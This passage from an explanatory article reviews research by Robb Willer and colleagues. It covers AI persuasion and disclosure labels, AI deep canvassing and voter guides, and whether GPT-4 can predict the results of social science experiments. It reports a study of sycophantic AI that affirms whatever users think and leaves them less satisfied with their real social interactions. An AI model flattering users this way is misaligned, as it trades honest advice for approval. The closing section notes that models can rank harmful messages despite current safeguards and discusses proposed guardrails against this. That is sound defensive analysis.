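The 9.74 points are not comparable with the 2 to 4 points in the 2022 experiments. The team deliberately chose issues on which few people have firm opinions, and it had no control group that read a neutral text. The figure is therefore the change from before to after reading, some of which might have occurred without the message.

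The experiment makes it unlikely that labels would neutralize AI persuasion, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. Compared with no label, the AI label changed persuasion by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from -1.73 to 1.96. A label could therefore still reduce the effect of a message by up to 1.7 points, or nearly a fifth. Compared with the human label, the reduction could be as large as 2.9 points. The comparison with no label is more useful for policy, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabeled.

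Older participants were an exception, as the AI label made messages 3.13 points less persuasive to them than the human label did (interval from 0.46 to 5.80). Age was the only one of five background characteristics that changed the labels' effect, and the result was barely significant after the team corrected for multiple tests, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, labels would have a larger effect in elections than the overall average suggests, because older Americans vote at higher rates.

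The label's wording may also matter. An "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" sounds more impressive than the plain notice a law would probably require, and Gallegos and colleagues note that the claim of expertise could have offset any distrust of AI. Labels have worked in other settings. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues found that labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label weakened messages that corrected health misinformation, though less so when the arguments were strong. One plausible explanation for the difference is that images persuade by seeming to record real events, while readers can judge an argument without knowing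 who made it.

Stanford University (2025) reported in November that people were more open to opposing views when they thought the arguments came from AI, because they saw AI as more objective. It also said that the researchers urge caution about using AI in political discourse.

Willer has said little about regulation in his own name. In a November 2025 interview for Stanford's business school, he said the team wanted to know whether AI messages "could be as persuasive as messages that were generated by humans" (Walsh, 2025, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*). An earlier article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, quoted Bai on the strength of the results.

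Willer took his clearest policy position jointly with Bai and other colleagues in the July 2025 paper. They wrote that their findings "should engender urgency among policymakers" who are deciding which uses of LLMs to regulate, but thought it too early to recommend a particular policy with confidence. They listed options including mandatory disclosure, digital watermarks, detection systems, and models that refuse questionable requests for political messages, particularly messages supporting false claims. They were most worried about people using LLMs to impersonate large numbers of citizens, for instance by flooding elected officials with letters from invented constituents. Labels would do little to prevent this, since anyone faking letters would leave them off.

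A limited search of interviews and articles found no statement by Willer on wider risks from AI, such as people losing control of advanced systems.

### Helpful uses and other risks

The ability to change minds can also serve purposes that many people would welcome. Willer describes the AI for Public Benefit Lab as testing how AI can benefit people and civic life and studying its risks. Three of the lab's recent working papers illustrate both the benefits and the risks.

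The first experiment is about deep canvassing, in which a canvasser and a voter have a long, nonjudgmental conversation and exchange personal stories. Deep canvassing can reduce prejudice for months, but it takes a lot of work. In the three field experiments in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters, or about 30 each. If an LLM could do deep canvassing, it could hold far more conversations.

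In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues report a preregistered experiment with 1,108 American adults. One condition was a conversation with an LLM about immigration, and the other was a conversation with the same structure about smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14. The effects were small, but five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale.

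Attitudes changed most when the AI asked about a participant's experience with immigrants, the participant said they had none, and the AI then told a story about a particular immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. This contrasts with Hackenburg's finding that factual claims drive persuasion, perhaps because prejudice toward a group depends less on facts than opinions about a policy do. But Costello and colleagues found this pattern by analyzing transcripts and did not assign people to hear stories or facts, so the participants whose conversations followed it may have been easier to persuade anyway. An LLM also can't tell a true story about a friend, as a canvasser can, so an organization using one would face the ethical question of whether its stories must be real.

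For the second project, the team built an AI voter guide that draws its answers from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, because ordinary chatbots can invent facts about candidates or give outdated information. According to Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, the team tested the guide during the 2024 election cycle in a preregistered experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred. People who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less partisan animosity, and chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences. They also rated the guide accurate, trustworthy and unbiased.

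These results are encouraging, especially because the comparison group also had access to information. But the summary gives no effect sizes, and people who intend to vote may not do so. Users may also trust an inaccurate guide, since Hackenburg's participants were poor at noticing false claims. An independent check of the guide's answers would be better evidence of its accuracy. The team plans a similar check in its next project, with the nonprofit VoteMate, and will compare VoteMate's assistant with leading LLMs on accuracy and neutrality.

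The third paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), is about personal advice instead of politics. Willer is one of its eight authors. It reports five preregistered studies, with 3,075 participants, of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to affirm whatever their users think. The main study split 1,364 Americans into four groups, which had a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

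By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They did not spend less time with others, but they were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the team had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so it is more a reason for concern than a firm conclusion. The finding about effort is even more limited because it comes from a separate study in which people had one conversation with an AI and then predicted how hard it would be to feel understood by someone close to them.

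People may choose sycophantic AI even when they have alternatives. In the last study, 500 participants tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Simply letting users pick a style is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

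## Predicting the results of experiments with language models

Testing one message properly takes hundreds of people. If an LLM could predict the results of these tests, researchers could spend their money on testing only the most promising messages. Willer and three colleagues, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and Isaias Ghezae, tested whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could make such predictions. They published the final results in *Nature* in 2026 as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*.

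The team built an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments, all on nationally representative samples of Americans. The archive covers 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants.

### How the method works

The team did not ask GPT-4 which treatment would work best. It used the model to simulate the participants, then analyzed their answers as if they came from a real experiment:

1. The prompt describes an American with a particular profile, including traits such as age, gender, race, education and party.
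2. It gives the text that this person would read in one condition of the experiment.
3. It asks how the person would answer the survey question. The model's estimate is one simulated participant.
4. The researchers repeat this with many profiles and average the simulated answers within each condition.
5. They subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's. The difference is the predicted treatment effect.

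Suppose an experiment tests a message in favor of a carbon tax, and participants rate their support from 0 to 100. If the simulated participants average 62 after reading the message and 52 after reading a neutral text, the raw prediction is an effect of 10 points. That is probably too high, because GPT-4 tends to exaggerate effects. In the August 2024 working paper that preceded the *Nature* article, the team multiplied predictions by 0.56, which would reduce this one to 5.6 points.

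### How accurate the predictions were

The working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The *Nature* article also reports a strong correlation, but it covers a slightly different set of effects and its comparison with human forecasters is more modest.

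| | Working paper (2024) | *Nature* article (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments | 70 | 70 |
| Treatment effects | 476 | 469 |
| Participants | 105,165 | 119,330 |
| Accuracy compared with human forecasters | Equal or better | Similar to pooled forecasts |
| Additional megastudies | 9, with 346 effects | 15, with 606 effects |

GPT-4 could have been repeating results from its training data. To check this, the team looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted online before the training data ended. The correlation for these was 0.90 in the working paper, higher than for the archive as a whole, and it remained high in the final version. Memorized results therefore can't explain the model's success. The training data may still have included similar experiments, which human experts would also have read about.

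A correlation of 0.85 is impressive, but correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is double the true effect. Some of GPT-4's error came from exaggerating effects in this way. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* article, says GPT-4 predicted effects about twice their true size, which roughly matches the correction factor.

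This matters when researchers decide how many participants to recruit. The number needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a team that planned for a 10-point effect when the real one was 5 would recruit only a quarter of the people it needed.

A single correction factor also assumes that the model overestimates effects by about the same amount everywhere, and other evidence suggests that it doesn't. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, to predict how often people would click on different versions of news headlines. The predictions recovered only 39% of the real treatment effect. Multiplying them by 0.56 would have reduced that to about 22%, increasing the error. The model, outcome and prompting method all differed from those in the *Nature* study, so it is hard to say which was responsible. But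 anyone predicting a new kind of experiment should first check the correction against some real results.

GPT-4 compares well with people, even against pooled forecasts, which are usually more accurate than a typical person's because averaging cancels out some individual errors. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found much the same in a separate test on a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, against 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so the ability appeared quite suddenly between two generations of models.

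People and models also seem to make different mistakes. According to Bickley, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts in the *Nature* study gave more accurate results than either alone.

### Harder cases

GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the actual effects in the 15 megastudies than in the main archive, though about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. One likely reason is that a megastudy compares treatments with the same purpose, like the 25 in the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, and their effects are often similar. The main archive covers many different questions, and it is easier to tell an experiment with a large effect from one with almost none than to rank a dozen reasonable messages about the same thing.

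Unfortunately, a campaign or health agency would most want to use the model to rank similar messages. The comparison with experts is somewhat reassuring, since such organizations already rely on expert judgment, but it also reflects how hard the experts find the task.

The predictions were also weaker for field experiments, which measure what people do outside a survey. GPT-4 was simulating people who read a text and answered a question, while participants in a field experiment may ignore the message or forget it before they act. *The AI interviewer*, which reviews several such tests, describes a more positive finding by Chen and colleagues, who predicted the results of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy. That score isn't comparable with a correlation, and a model's training data may include descriptions of experiments from well-known economics papers.

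GPT-4 predicted treatment effects fairly well within most demographic groups, with somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples. But it was also poor at predicting how much more one group would respond than another. For example, if a message raises support by 5 points among Democrats and 4 among Republicans, a model that predicts 4.5 for both is nearly right about each group but predicts no difference between them.

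A large replication with GPT-4 had a similar problem. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues simulated 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, warns that good results for average effects in representative samples may not carry over to particular groups.

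This is a serious limitation for Willer's own research. Moral reframing is a claim about an interaction, namely that an argument based on purity or loyalty will move conservatives more than liberals. A model that predicts average effects well could help choose a message for the whole public, but it can't yet be trusted to predict which message would work better with each side.

### Simulating opinions and individuals

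A language model can predict a treatment effect well even when it predicts people's opinions badly. In the carbon tax example, suppose that real participants average 48 after reading the message and 42 after the neutral text. The simulated averages of 62 and 52 are then too high by 14 and 10 points, which would be large errors for an opinion poll. But subtracting one average from the other removes the error they share, and the corrected prediction of 5.6 points is close to the real effect of 6.

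A language model can predict the results of experiments well even if it estimates public opinion poorly, so evidence about one ability is only indirect evidence about the other. Much of the criticism of simulated participants concerns how well they estimate opinions.

In the strongest recent example, the Pew Research Center tested synthetic surveys based on "digital twins", simulations of particular real people. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same study, adds that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

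Ashokkumar and colleagues found the opposite for Republicans, with the model predicting treatment effects slightly more accurately for Republican samples. This difference illustrates why the two tasks need separate tests. The two studies' results are more consistent on race, since GPT-4 predicted treatment effects more accurately for white samples.

The Pew Research Center has a stake in the question because it is known for interviewing people. It accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but better models wouldn't resolve its objection that asking real people for their views is part of the point of polling.

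Willer has also worked on simulating individuals. In a working paper listed by Stanford University's AI for Public Benefit Lab, Joon Sung Park, Willer and nine colleagues built simulations of about 1,000 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, and an LLM then used the transcript to answer survey questions as that person would.

Participants did not always give the same answers when asked the same questions two weeks apart, so the team scored the simulations relative to people's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 68% of that person's answers, its score is 68 divided by 80, or 85%. The average score on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, was also 85%. The adjustment is fair because no model should be expected to predict a person better than the person does, but "85% accurate"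 is easily misread to mean that the simulation got 85% of the answers right.

Others have found digital twins much less impressive. Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that they don't yet replicate the views of the people they are modeled on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies. The twins drew on each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, but the average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2. The paper describes five distortions, including stereotyping and too little variation between individuals.

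Part of the conflict with Park's result comes from the scoring. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a simulation that always agrees will match 80% of answers without distinguishing between people. The share of matching answers can therefore be high even when the correlation is close to zero. Park's long interviews may also have captured more about each person than survey answers do. But correlation is the more relevant test for a researcher who wants to know how individuals differ, and the twins did badly on it.

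Simulated answers can also depend on a question's exact wording. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The changes significantly reduced the match between human and LLM ratings, by an amount that varied between models. Schröder and colleagues argue that LLMs are likely to respond differently from people when the material is new, and they advise researchers to validate a simulation for each experiment. This advice is also sensible for predictions of treatment effects, although the study tested only ratings and GPT-4's success with unpublished experiments is evidence that its predictions don't depend entirely on familiar texts.

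### Newer models

There is limited evidence on whether newer models do better than GPT-4, though it would be natural to expect so, since GPT-4 is old by now. The *Nature* article reports that correlations were also high for prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is useful for science because a company can change or retire a private model such as GPT-4, after which nobody can repeat the research.

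Further training on real experiments also improves models' predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and trained models on them. In studies not used for training, the best model's predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better than before the training. This is a promising way to reduce errors in simulated opinions, but the 36% figure doesn't measure how much better the model became at predicting treatment effects, which depend on differences between conditions.

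For opinion polls, using a newer model may not be enough. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes four studies, the first three with largely discouraging results, and finds that newer models did not reduce the errors. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Pew's results suggest the same thing.

Newer models are also harder to test fairly, because their training data probably includes many of the experiments in the archive and perhaps the article about them. A convincing test would use experiments with unpublished results and record the models' predictions before anyone collected the data. Until someone does this with current models, the published correlations are best treated as results for GPT-4 and the other models the team tested. They may not apply even to the lab's public demo, which uses GPT-4o-mini to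 save money.

### Using predictions alongside people

Willer and his colleagues argue for using LLMs to supplement human participants, not to replace them. They surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks, and used the archive to assess three applications: piloting studies, choosing which treatments to test, and identifying findings that need replication.

In all three, a person still runs the experiment that determines the answer. A team with 50 possible messages might simulate responses to all of them and test the best ten on people. If the model ranks some messages wrongly, the team loses a few good ideas but doesn't publish a false result.

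Predictions can also make the final experiment more precise. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) consider simulated answers an unreliable substitute for human ones and study ways to combine the two. Roughly, a researcher gets predictions for many cases, collects real answers for some of them, and uses the average gap between the two to correct the remaining predictions. Good predictions reduce the number of people needed for a given level of precision. Poor ones reduce it little or not at all, but the correction keeps them from biasing the result.

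*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that better prompts and extra training can make simulations useful for exploring ideas, but don't provide the statistical guarantees that researchers need to confirm a finding. Calibrating the simulations against human data can provide them if its assumptions hold. This seems right, and it fits the *Nature* results well. GPT-4's rankings were good enough to guide a search, but its effect sizes needed to be corrected with human data.

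The third application is deciding which published experiments to repeat first, since researchers can't repeat them all. If a study reports a large effect where the model predicts almost none, it is a good candidate. Such a check might help researchers decide whether to prioritize repeating studies such as Feinberg and Willer's 2015 work on moral reframing. This application connects with Willer's interest in whether published findings hold up, the subject of his 2026 commentary in *Nature*.

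However, researchers should use the model only to choose which findings to retest. A finding could differ from the model's prediction because it is false or because it is true but surprising, and surprising findings are often the most valuable. The model may also have learned the field's mistakes, in which case it would confidently predict a famous effect that doesn't exist.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett have raised a broader objection, warning that AI can create "illusions of understanding" in science. As Bickley explains their argument, researchers may take an LLM's accurate forecast or plausible explanation as a sign that they understand the behavior behind it. This could easily happen with moral reframing. A model might correctly predict that a purity message will raise support for environmental laws, but researchers would still need experiments to find out why the message works.

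This is a strong reason not to treat prediction as the whole of social science, but a weak objection to using a model for pilot studies. Human experts also make forecasts they can't fully explain, and funders use those forecasts. The danger is greater if cheap simulations draw researchers toward outcomes a model can predict, such as which text Americans will find persuasive, and away from populations and settings poorly represented in its training data.

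### Misuse and second-order guardrails

The same ability could help someone rank harmful messages by how well they would work. Existing safeguards mostly stop a model from writing such messages, and do less to stop it from evaluating messages that a person supplies. Willer and his colleagues therefore proposed "second-order" guardrails, which would restrict the use of models to simulate people's reactions to harmful content. They told OpenAI and Anthropic about their findings before making them public.

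The proposal addresses a real gap but would be hard to apply. A health agency trying to learn which false rumors most need a response would ask a model much the same question as someone trying to spread them, so a strict rule would block useful research. Companies could perhaps give vetted researchers wider access, but they can't do much about open-weight models, which also predicted treatment effects well and which people can run without any company's safeguards.
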